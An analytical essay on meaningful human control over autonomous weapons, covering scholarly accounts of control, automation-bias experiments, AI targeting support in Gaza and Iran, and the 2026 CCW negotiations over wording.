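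The table applies the four accounts to a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile, a munition that hunts for radars for hours, and a commander who approves a long list of targets from a decision-support system. Horowitz and Scharre discuss supervised ship defences directly, and the role-based account covers both the gun and the munition. Most of the other verdicts are inferences from the conditions each account sets.

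| Account | Ship's gun against missiles | Radar-hunting munition over a wide area | Long list of recommended targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Control | Doubtful, because the operator's information goes out of date | Control if the commander can judge each target; none if approval is a reflex |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Control, if the gun reliably recognises missiles and someone understands its limits | No control where civilians may be near a radar; possible in empty areas | No control if the commander overestimates the software |
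| Role-based account | Control, as an agreed exception at level 4 | No control (level 5) | Permissible in form (level 2, or level 3 by exception); no control if approval is a formality |
| Ekelhof | Probably control, exercised mostly before the attack | Doubtful, because nobody in the process has checked the particular radar | Depends on who checked the list before it reached the commander |

### A ship's gun with seconds to react

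The gun can be acceptable under all four accounts, for different reasons. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries that have supervised defences like this for ships, vehicles or bases. For them, control consists of the rules of engagement, the decision to switch the system on and the supervision. For Ekelhof, most of the important decisions would also come before the missile appears, when officers write the rules and decide when the crew may use the automatic mode.

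Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether the gun responds to the right things. In their own example, which is historically doubtful, a British ship's gun ignored an Argentine Exocet during the Falklands War because it classified the French-made missile as friendly. The crew wanted to stop enemy missiles, but the system sorted missiles by type. On their account, people can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine, for instance by giving driverless cars a separate lane. A navy could similarly keep friendly aircraft out of the gun's sector.

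The accounts no longer agree if a crewed aircraft approaches instead of a missile. Horowitz and Scharre include defences against planes among their examples of existing human control. Under the role-based account, bare supervision is enough only when the targets are objects, so a person would have to approve an attack on a crewed aircraft. There may not be time for this, and the captain would then have to choose between breaking the rule and risking the ship.

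What the supervisor contributes is also in some doubt. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Scharre themselves cite the incident as a real example of an "accountability gap", in which a system hits the wrong target and it is unclear who should answer for it. A supervisor who has only a few seconds to overrule the machine, and no independent view of the target, can hardly act as a fail-safe. The case for the gun therefore depends mainly on what it shoots at and where, and only a little on the supervisor.

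### A munition that hunts radars for hours

Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars and attacks them without further action by an operator. In a hypothetical case, a commander sends such a munition over a large area after checking that the known radar sites are far from civilians. In the sixth hour, a mobile radar switches on next to a hospital.

For Horowitz and Scharre, much depends on what the commander knew at launch. They do not require that anyone be able to recall the munition, because weapons have never had to meet that requirement. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because very little changes on the ground during the few seconds a stone from a sling is in the air, while over nine hours the information that made the launch lawful may become worthless. Their condition on design could justify a time limit, since they list such limits among the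 means of keeping a weapon controllable, but they do not say how long is too long. In a later CNAS brief (2016), Scharre and Sayler acknowledged that a weapon free to choose its targets over a wide area raises new legal, ethical and safety questions.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the munition fails the test in this setting because the hospital, which matters to the commander, doesn't affect what the munition does. The munition relies on a radar signal as a proxy for a military target, much as the wolf detector relied on snow as a proxy for a wolf. The same munition could pass over open sea or empty desert, where a radar is very likely to be a military target with nobody else nearby.

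Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss a more permissive view from the scholar Roorda, who argued that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. They agree that a person can be in control from far away and well in advance, but they doubt that current procedures are enough. Requiring a general to understand a weapon and the circumstances of its use does not ensure that the general will. Drawing on the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, they list what the general would have to assess, including the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that place, its resistance to hacking, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

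The role-based account most clearly rules out meaningful control in this case. Nobody is there to act as a fail-safe in the sixth hour, and the commander can plausibly tell a court that the hospital was unforeseeable. A radio link would change this conclusion if it let an operator look at each radar and approve the strike. But if an enemy jammed the link, the munition would be either useless or autonomous again.

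On Ekelhof's account, control can be spread over many people, but it must still extend to the target. The F-16 pilot never saw the compound, but intelligence staff and lawyers had examined it before take-off. Nobody has examined the radar beside the hospital, because it was not there during planning. The account might seem the most lenient of the four, since planners may have drawn up the search area and its restrictions with care, but their control did not extend to this particular target.

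### A long list of targets

Suppose decision-support software recommends 80 targets and a commander has an hour to approve or reject them, which leaves 45 seconds for each. The commander is in the loop, but could still be doing much the same thing as the person at the fire button.

The role-based account has trouble here. A program that suggests targets for a person to choose from is at level 2, which would be permissible by default, whereas the ship's gun needs a special exception. Yet the crew may understand their gun much better than the commander understands the list. The list would be permissible automatically if the account did not also require the person to really fill the three roles, rather than just occupy a place in the procedure.

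The other accounts directly address what the commander knows. Horowitz and Scharre allow the commander to rely on analysts who have examined a target, because those analysts answer for their own work. Software cannot be held responsible, so if it has replaced the analysts, somebody else must take over their responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would look for a person who understands the software's errors and expects to answer for the strike. For Ekelhof, the 45 seconds matter less than what happened before them. If people have spent days on each file, a quick approval at the end is harmless. But if the software assembled the files and the commander is the first person to read them, most of the control she found in the F-16 mission is gone.

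### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Much therefore depends on whether people really check a machine's output. *Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is *algorithm aversion*.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer.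 The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the cases where they received advice. With AI advice, the estimated probability of a change was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is plausible, but few participants can have been at the expert end, since only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

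In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 future officers, cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, and the civilians in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

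Cadets and civilians showed similar levels of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The comparison with automation bias is doubtful. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect, so about half of the cadets' 516 trials should have included correct advice. The reported 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten. The researchers counted every unchanged answer as a rejection, so the total probably includes many trials in which cadets had already identified the aircraft correctly.

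The finding on wrong advice is more solid, and it counts against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever appears on a screen. It does not show that West Point's training made the difference, because the cadets were already better at the task (77% correct in practice, against 52% for the civilians) and took the test three years later, when AI had become much more familiar. The cadets were also students earning a small course credit, and officers in a war may respond differently.

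Perhaps the most important difference from the commander's list is that participants in both studies formed their own opinion of the aircraft before they saw any advice. A commander with a list sees the machine's answer first, and may never form an independent opinion to compare it with. The experiments also varied the accuracy of the advice. According to earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more errors of this kind with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

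People can also err by rejecting correct information from a machine. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The case is awkward for accounts that rely on the human as a fail-safe, since overriding the machine is not always safer. But it gives little support to those who would remove the human, because the crew's mistake was to ignore information they should have weighed.

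### Decision-support systems in Gaza and Iran

Armies already use such systems on a large scale. Outsiders' knowledge of the software is considerably more certain than their knowledge of the people who use it.

In Gaza, the Israeli army used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports alleged that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike after Lavender produced a potential target. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* report of December 2024, they think that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They make this point in a footnote and do not examine the controversy further, so the allegation cannot safely be treated as either proved or refuted.

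Their version would not settle whether the control was meaningful. If commanders set the confidence score that the software's recommendations needed before they would accept them, then humans certainly made a decision, and an investigator would know whom to question about it. But that decision covered the list as a whole. A commander who accepts a hypothetical accuracy of nine in ten also accepts that the tenth person will be misidentified, without knowing who that person is. Setting a threshold cannot replace the verification that the rule of precautions requires.

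The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Its use before 2026 is fairly well documented. Kahn and colleagues cite Georgetown University research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven to target about a hundred times faster. With 20 people, the corps performed as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

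The evidence on the 2026 war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran is mostly journalistic. Drawing on a Bloomberg report from March 2026, Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of Maven, which gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. They regard AI decision support as a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. One cannot tell from the number of targets how carefully anyone examined them, or conclude from speed alone that commanders simply approved what the software recommended.

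The reduction from 2,000 people to 20 matters most for Ekelhof's account. Many of the 2,000 may only have passed information along, in which case software could replace them without loss of judgement. Others may have noticed that a building on the list was a school. To apply any of the four accounts to Gaza or Iran, an investigator would need to know which of these people the software replaced, how long the remaining officers spent on each recommendation, and how often they rejected one.

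## How states reworded human control in UN documents

In September 2026, the governments negotiating in Geneva agreed by consensus that compliance with the law requires "control and human judgment" with regard to autonomous weapons. They left out the campaigners' adjective, "meaningful", and moved "human" from the start of the phrase to just before "judgment". Delegations had argued over such details for years. Some hoped and others feared that a court or a critic might one day read the phrase as a legal duty in its own right.

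### Why Washington prefers "judgment"

In November 2012, five months before Article 36 published the phrase "meaningful human control", the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09. The directive, revised in January 2023, requires designs that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by the people who command or operate the weapons. Neither version bans autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most new types before development starts and again before troops receive them.

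The United States explained the wording in a 2018 working paper for the GGE. It chose "appropriate" for its flexibility, because the right amount of judgement varies between weapons, missions and even the functions of a single weapon. It chose "judgment" because an operator may control every aspect of a weapon and still approve its suggested strikes by reflex. This operator closely resembles Article 36's person at the fire button. Article 36 concluded that such a person has no real control, whereas the United States concluded that the person has control but exercises hardly any judgement.

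The United States says that people exercise judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander can make all of these decisions before launch, and the American wording does not require any way to change or cancel the attack afterwards. This suits armed forces that want their weapons to keep working after an enemy has jammed the radio links.

The United States was still resisting the word "control" in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a bulletin from the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. It objected that human control was a new term, that international humanitarian law did not require it, and that states understood it differently. It also opposed combining judgement and control "in a single package", because this would leave even more room for different interpretations. It wanted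 the group to spell out the existing rules and the measures that help implement them.

The complaint about interpretations is fair, since even scholars of human control disagree about what it requires. But the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not appear in IHL either, and states would probably disagree just as much about which level is appropriate.

### The guiding principles and the votes in New York

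In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that avoided the dispute. The principles require humans to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because people cannot transfer accountability to a machine. Otherwise they refer to "human-machine interaction", a neutral term that does not specify how much control a person has and covers both a pilot aiming a bomb and someone pressing a fire button.

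Under the principles, this interaction should ensure compliance with international law and may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. How much is necessary depends on factors including the circumstances of the operation and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. The 2026 drafts repeat this list of factors almost word for word.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used stronger language. In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief of July 2023, he called for a binding treaty by 2026. It would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with IHL, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. If the first "and" means that a weapon must meet both conditions, the ban would cover only weapons that are already unlawful to use. Guterres and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, made a joint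 appeal for a treaty in October 2023 and renewed it on 25 August 2026.

The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on, among other things, the role of humans in the use of force. The resolutions of 2024 and 2025 also passed by large majorities. A government could vote for any of them without deciding whether control has to be meaningful, so the majorities suggest support for the talks more than for any particular wording.

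### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

In Geneva, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, needed wording that no government would object to. His November 2024 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the Americans' "judgement" and something close to their "appropriate" with the "control" that campaigners wanted.

"Meaningful" suggests a minimum level of control, though nobody has agreed what it is, while "context-appropriate" suggests a level that varies with the situation. A ship's gun on the open sea might sensibly need little human involvement and a weapon over a town a great deal, but the phrase does not rule out contexts where almost none would be appropriate. "Judgement and control" was already a compromise for many delegations. Belgium later reminded the group that these delegations, including its own, had begun by asking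 for "meaningful human control".

Many states supported the compromise. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took this view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, states that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law (part three, paragraph 6). The draft therefore presents control as a means to compliance, not as valuable in itself. Paragraph 7 lists five measures through which states "should" ensure such control. "Should" is weaker than the "must" that the draft uses elsewhere, for instance for holding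 individuals accountable.

By July 2026 the chair had turned the rolling text into a draft report with numbered paragraphs. Paragraph 36 required "human judgement and control", without the qualifier "context-appropriate", and set out measures (a) to (d). A separate sentence, modelled on the guiding principles, now addressed context. The draft also stated that "human judgement and control" did not necessarily mean constant direct human control.

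In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the four measures in full detail and to start negotiating a treaty on the basis of the draft. It also objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer included a provision restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". These objectives, such as tanks, warships and military radars, are military regardless of how they are being used. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a military objective only while it carries soldiers, who may get off between the launch of the weapon and the strike.

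The December draft used a looser expression, "military objects", although the ICRC cited it as an example of the provision. The table compares the December measures with those the group debated at its final session, by which time the chair had moved them to paragraph 38.

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025, part III, paragraph 7 | Chair's revision, week of 31 August 2026, paragraph 38 |
| --- | --- | --- |
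| Command | (A) A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics | (a) Much the same |
| Limits on the operation | (B) Limits on types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements | (b) The same, without the number of engagements |
| Changes to the mission | (C) The system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention | (c) No substantial modification unless a human makes or authorises it |
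| Switching off | (D) Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself | (d) Timely deactivation or neutralisation |
| Place and type of object | (E) A defined perimeter, and only military objects | No equivalent |

### "Human" moves to the other side of "control"

The group met for the last time under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair now proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the earlier wording, "human" presumably describes both judgement and control, but the new word order leaves open whether the control must be human.

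An automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript (2026) records delegations' reasons. The United Kingdom supported the new order because armed forces control their weapons in many ways, only some of which are human mechanisms. In its view, the essential human contribution is the judgement the law requires about an attack's expected effects. Control measures, some applied to people and others to equipment, then put this judgement into practice.

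Israel had long objected to the old phrase. It argued that readers could take "human judgment and control", as a single concept, to mean that somebody must control the weapon throughout its operation. People can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. Singapore thought the change was a step in the right direction. Australia, which does not regard control and human judgement as a separate legal obligation, also supported it.

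Among the critics, Panama called human control and oversight the reason the group existed. It denied that the concept was vague, since states had discussed it for more than ten years. It also said that courts would need human control to establish who was responsible for a war crime. Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one if the paragraph still described the human role in deciding how much control was necessary. Norway, which already considered "human judgment and control" a major concession, was very sceptical. Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended putting "human" before both nouns.

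Pakistan made the most pointed criticism. If the text expressly describes only judgement as human, a reader may conclude that a machine could control itself. But people limit the weapon's area of operation, set its target profile and keep the means to switch it off, so control is human as well.

Pakistan seems to be right about this, but if every limit counts as human control because a person once set it, the word "human" excludes very little, since somebody always wrote the software. The chair's paragraph 36 also stated that human beings exercise the control "directly or indirectly", and Greece and Colombia pointed out that this made the control human again, whatever the word order. The more important disagreement was about when people have to exercise control.

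### One decision before launch, or the ability to act on later ones

The chair's revised paragraph 36 allowed humans to exercise indirect control, "provided they determine", based on the anticipated effects, that the use of the weapon will comply with international humanitarian law. Both sides criticised the clause.

Israel thought the paragraph demanded too much, because it could require a human determination for each particular use. It held that IHL requires a lawful result but leaves the decision-making process to states. Israel proposed keeping the statement that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, with the sole condition that the use of the weapon complies with IHL. The paragraph would then no longer have required anyone to determine compliance beforehand. Since armies already have to comply with IHL, the new condition would have added nothing to their duties.

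Norway and Pakistan thought the clause demanded too little. Pakistan feared that a government could satisfy the clause by determining in good faith, before launch, that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway pointed to the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I, which may require commanders to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

Ireland proposed instead that humans would have to make the necessary judgements and remain able to act on them throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to imply constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in practice. Air defences may have only seconds to deal with an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack, and that an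 autonomous weapon's onboard systems might abort it later than a human operator could.

Norway had a good answer to Singapore. It read the Irish wording as requiring that somebody be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law calls for one, which does not demand constant control. With a gun that fires at a missile seconds after detecting it, the law may require no further judgement between detection and firing. But if a commander learns, hours after launching a radar-hunting munition, that one of the radars stands next to a hospital, the law requires a new judgement, and the commander needs some way to act on it.

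The United States disliked the word "control" but acknowledged the concern about long gaps between a human judgement and the weapon's effects. It proposed a further measure on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement, and on monitoring and intervening in the weapon's operation, but only "to the extent feasible", a phrase familiar from the law on precautions. Under this wording, an army that had sent out a weapon it could no longer contact would be excused, unless the test also covered whether it could feasibly have chosen a different weapon.

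### Controlling the weapon and controlling its effects

The ICRC told the group that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. It did not consider this a new standard, because existing law already requires those who use a weapon to be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects.

An artillery crew cannot steer an ordinary shell after firing it, but it controls the shell's effects because it knows roughly where the shell will land, how large the explosion will be and, if it has prepared properly, who is nearby. An operator with a live video link and a stop button, by contrast, could have some control over the machine without knowing what it is about to hit.

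The distinction answers Israel's and Singapore's main worry, because nobody has to steer the weapon by hand or watch it constantly. Bulgaria took up the same idea. But the ICRC's version is stricter than it may sound, because it refers to a specific attack, and the ICRC counts each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack. A commander who knows only that a weapon is accurate on average, or that a region contains few civilians, does not control the weapon's effects in this sense.

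The ICRC's distinction also makes the measures in paragraph 38 more important. If nobody has to control the machine directly, its effects remain predictable mainly because people have restricted its targets, area, time and number of strikes. The ICRC therefore wanted the chair to restore the restriction to military objectives by nature and the reference to the number of engagements. On the number of engagements, Norway explained that a weapon's results are more likely to remain in line with what the commander intended at activation if it needs a new authorisation after a certain number of strikes. Denmark welcomed the deletion.

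### Requirements or a menu

Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Bangladesh warned that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options. It was equally concerned that indirect control might make the human role remote or procedural. The ICRC argued that the measures were already a minimum and set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or number of hours, so armies could still adapt the details to each weapon.

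Israel regarded the measures as practical tools for some situations and wanted to introduce the list with the words "can include, where appropriate". Canada did not think they were cumulative obligations, and Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This ambiguity was useful for reaching consensus by Friday, but commanders would eventually need to know whether the measures were mandatory.

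The United States again took a mixed position. It considered three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. It found the word "can" too weak in paragraph 38(b), since being able to limit the effects does not by itself satisfy the law. But it had practical and legal objections to subparagraph (c), on changes to the mission parameters. It also did not want to require "timely" deactivation, because IHL sets no abstract time limits on the operation of weapons.

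China, by contrast, wanted the older, stronger phrase back, with human control as a core element, but found the references to scale, duration and area too limiting. The United States resisted the phrase but proposed tightening one of the measures. A government's preferred phrase is therefore a poor guide to the restrictions it would accept.

The draft was not very clear about which human it referred to. Belgium noticed that subparagraph (c) allowed any human to approve a change to the mission, so even an employee of the manufacturer could approve new parameters proposed by the weapon. It suggested specifying a human who operates the system. Two academic delegations, from Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must be able to anticipate its effects. This wording, taken from the rule of precautions, would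 have closed the loophole Belgium noticed, because a manufacturer's employee does not normally plan attacks.

### What the group adopted on 4 September

By Friday the group had almost agreed, but its last scheduled meeting ended before it reached agreement. The chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a conference continue past its scheduled end, and called the delegates back for the evening.

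Before the break, Turkey said it would join the consensus on the basis that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL, according to the United Nations transcript. It did not accept that they require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Turkey's statement does not bind other states, but it shows that a government could accept the wording while denying that it changed anything.

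The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, that night. Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, quotes the passage and calls the consensus a significant breakthrough and the definition a mixed success. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". The final version only requires them to operate together, so it could cover sensors in a loose network that happen to supply data to a weapon.

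Some of the argument about control was now about this definition. The chair explained on Friday that a "specific group of targets" means a group the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they choose only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the weapon still meets the definition. A weapon sent against all tanks in an area therefore counts as autonomous, even though a person chose tanks as the target.

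A week later, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch told the committee preparing the review conference that the report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. He added that the report specifies how people exercise them and sets out relevant measures. Italy mentioned that people may do so directly or indirectly, so the qualification that Sri Lanka had called a loophole remained in the report. The United States named the explanation of the human element as one of the group's two main advances.

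Austria complained that the outcome was well below its expectations, that important paragraphs had been deleted, and that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Earlier in the week, Spain had said that requests to delete whole paragraphs at this stage did not seem sensible, and Ukraine had found such deletions hard to support, according to another transcript from the United Nations (2026).

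France listed several matters missing from the report, including the review of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Those limits had been measure (c), to which the United States objected. Their omission is a serious loss for any account of control that relies on decisions made before launch, because control then depends heavily on whether the machine can alter the limits people set in advance. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

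Austria nevertheless called the agreed elements a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress made over three years but was a sufficient foundation for a treaty. The critics were probably wise not to reject the report, because their opponents had accepted it too and would find it harder to claim in November that there was nothing to negotiate about.

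### The review conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the review conference consider and endorse the elements, and that it decide by consensus how the work should continue. The second recommendation left the main question open, and governments had already begun to take sides on it in September.

Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Austria warned that another round of discussion alone would resolve nothing. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument, perhaps combined with political commitments. Panama thought the group should meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat the discussions of the past ten years. France favoured negotiations but was willing to look for a mandate that everyone could accept.

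India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technologies. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings and expert subgroups on legal and technical issues. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, but it evidently accepted the phrase "human control" if it did not commit states to common measures. It described human control as important for compliance with IHL, as long as each state could decide its form.

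The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. On the third day, the ICRC called on states in a statement to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". The ICRC had helped to shape the official wording but kept the campaigners' phrase for its public appeals.

According to Jurist, a legal news service, the pressure for a binding protocol came mainly from three Latin American states (Brazil, Mexico and Panama), three European ones (Austria, Belgium and Ireland) and New Zealand. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing international humanitarian law governs the technology. Because decisions required consensus, opposition from these and other military powers was enough to prevent a mandate for treaty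 negotiations.

Instead, the parties gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They postponed deciding whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the group has finished drafting. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted.

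The timetable also means the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline will pass without a treaty. The new mandate is stronger than the previous one in one respect, since the group now has to elaborate an instrument and not just its elements. But delegates will have to draft it without knowing whether "must" will create a legal obligation. At the end of the two years, the group is supposed to recommend what kind of instrument it should be, and the parties will again need consensus to adopt it.

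## Where "digital dehumanisation" came from and what it means

"Digital dehumanisation" is a complaint on behalf of the people whom autonomous weapons strike, whereas the Geneva argument was mostly about the people who use them. The phrase entered the campaign more than seven years after "meaningful human control". It goes back at least to November 2020, when the coalition wrote a new statement of its vision and values. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022) reproduces the statement, which lists "to counter digital dehumanisation" among the coalition's goals, directly after the demand for meaningful human control.

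It is unclear who coined the phrase "digital dehumanisation". *Identity 2.0 on Digital Dehumanisation*, a guest article by Awais and Surana for the campaign, refers to the campaign's decision to "adopt" the concept, and Human Rights Watch (2023) attributes the name to unspecified "experts". These remarks are weak evidence that the phrase came from outside the coalition.

The reasons for introducing the term are clearer. In June 2020 the campaign declared its solidarity with the Black Lives Matter protesters and admitted that it had failed to address racism in its own structures. In October it co-hosted a disarmament forum on race. On 2 November the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, said that "computer processing and algorithmic thinking" increasingly shaped people's lives, and urged people to value each other "not through calculation but through understanding" (*Statement by Campaign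 Coordinator Mary Wareham*, 2020).

Clare Conboy, the campaign's media manager, explained the new approach to campaigners on 24 March 2021. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Demanding the Future We Want* (2021), she told them that the wish to create killer robots was not separate from the desire to reduce human beings "down to 1s and 0s". The campaign credited its members, especially those of colour, with drawing its attention to the society in which people build and use the weapons. Awais and Surana thought the concept would also attract people who already campaigned on workers' rights or surveillance.

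Part of the idea was already in *Autonomy in weapons systems* (Moyes, 2019), which separated the risk of hitting the "wrong people" from concerns about "how and why a person is made the object of attack". The second concern applies even when the weapon hits the right people.

In *No Dehumanising Tech*, Laura Nolan, a programmer who had resigned from Google over the military's Project Maven, connected the phrase with an older criticism of bureaucracy. She drew on the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who argued that officials far removed from the results of their orders often cannot picture them. In her view, software increases the distance because employers judge engineers on whether the code works, not on what happens to the people in the database. Moyes made a similar point in Stop Killer Robots' interview *Real Stories*, describing the problem as "fitting the world into little boxes".

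### The definition and its four parts

An early version of the definition came from the campaign's outreach manager. Jones (2021), in *Digital Dehumanisation*, wrote that killer robots would process people instead of seeing them. The full definition is in Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), an explainer by the researcher Catherine Connolly. It has four parts:

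1. Data takes the place of a person. A weapon's sensors might record a heat signature and a pattern of movement.
2. The data drives a decision or an action. The weapon's software compares the readings with a target profile and finds a match.
3. The decision or action harms the person. The weapon fires.
4. Automation "removes or replaces human involvement or responsibility". Nobody decided to shoot this particular person.

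The fourth part is less clearly part of the definition than the others. Connolly puts it in a second sentence, as something the process does, along with depriving people of dignity. Stop Killer Robots' *Digital Dehumanisation*, the campaign's main page on the subject, leaves it out of the short definition. Without it, a bank clerk who reads an applicant's credit record and turns down the loan would be engaging in digital dehumanisation, even after talking with the applicant for an hour. The campaign can hardly mean this, so the fourth part must belong to the definition.

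The third part requires harm but not a mistake. A lender's software may correctly predict that an applicant would not repay, and the refusal still harms the applicant. Likewise, a weapon that kills an enemy soldier who is a lawful target has harmed that soldier.

Human Rights Watch suggested that the idea might extend to self-driving cars, which are a good test of what makes digital dehumanisation wrong. A car's sensors register a pedestrian as a moving shape. If the software classifies the shape correctly, the car brakes, and if it misclassifies the shape, the car may hit her. The car has turned her into data in both cases, but only the collision meets the third part of the definition. The wrong must therefore lie in harming people on the basis of such processing, not in the processing alone.

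The campaign does not always distinguish between harmful and harmless processing of people by machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Emerging tech and AI* complains that machines see people as "just another piece of code to be processed and sorted", which is also true of a car that brakes automatically for a pedestrian. SGI (2023), a Buddhist organisation that took part in the campaign's video series, gives a version of the definition without the word "negatively". Under that version, any effect on people's lives would count as digital dehumanisation, including the car saving the pedestrian's life.

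### From exam grades to weapons

Connolly places autonomous weapons at the severe end of a range of automated harms because the harm they do is injury or death. At the milder end, an algorithm gives a student an unfair grade or a bank's software refuses a mortgage. Welfare software can deny people benefits or wrongly flag them for fraud, and she cites a Swedish algorithm that stopped payments to as many as 70,000 unemployed people. Police and border forces use face recognition, which can put the wrong person in prison. She argues that these systems all work in the same basic way, with police software comparing the distance between someone's eyes and a weapon comparing weight, heat or movement.

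Jones had instead put weapons at the far end of "a spectrum of increasing automation". That scale is easily confused with severity, because autonomous weapons come at the far end of both. But an online lender can refuse a small loan with no human involvement, while a commander who approves 80 recommended targets in an hour is still formally deciding about each one. The bombing does far more harm, even though the loan refusal is more automated. Severity seems the better guide for a campaigner deciding which to worry about first.

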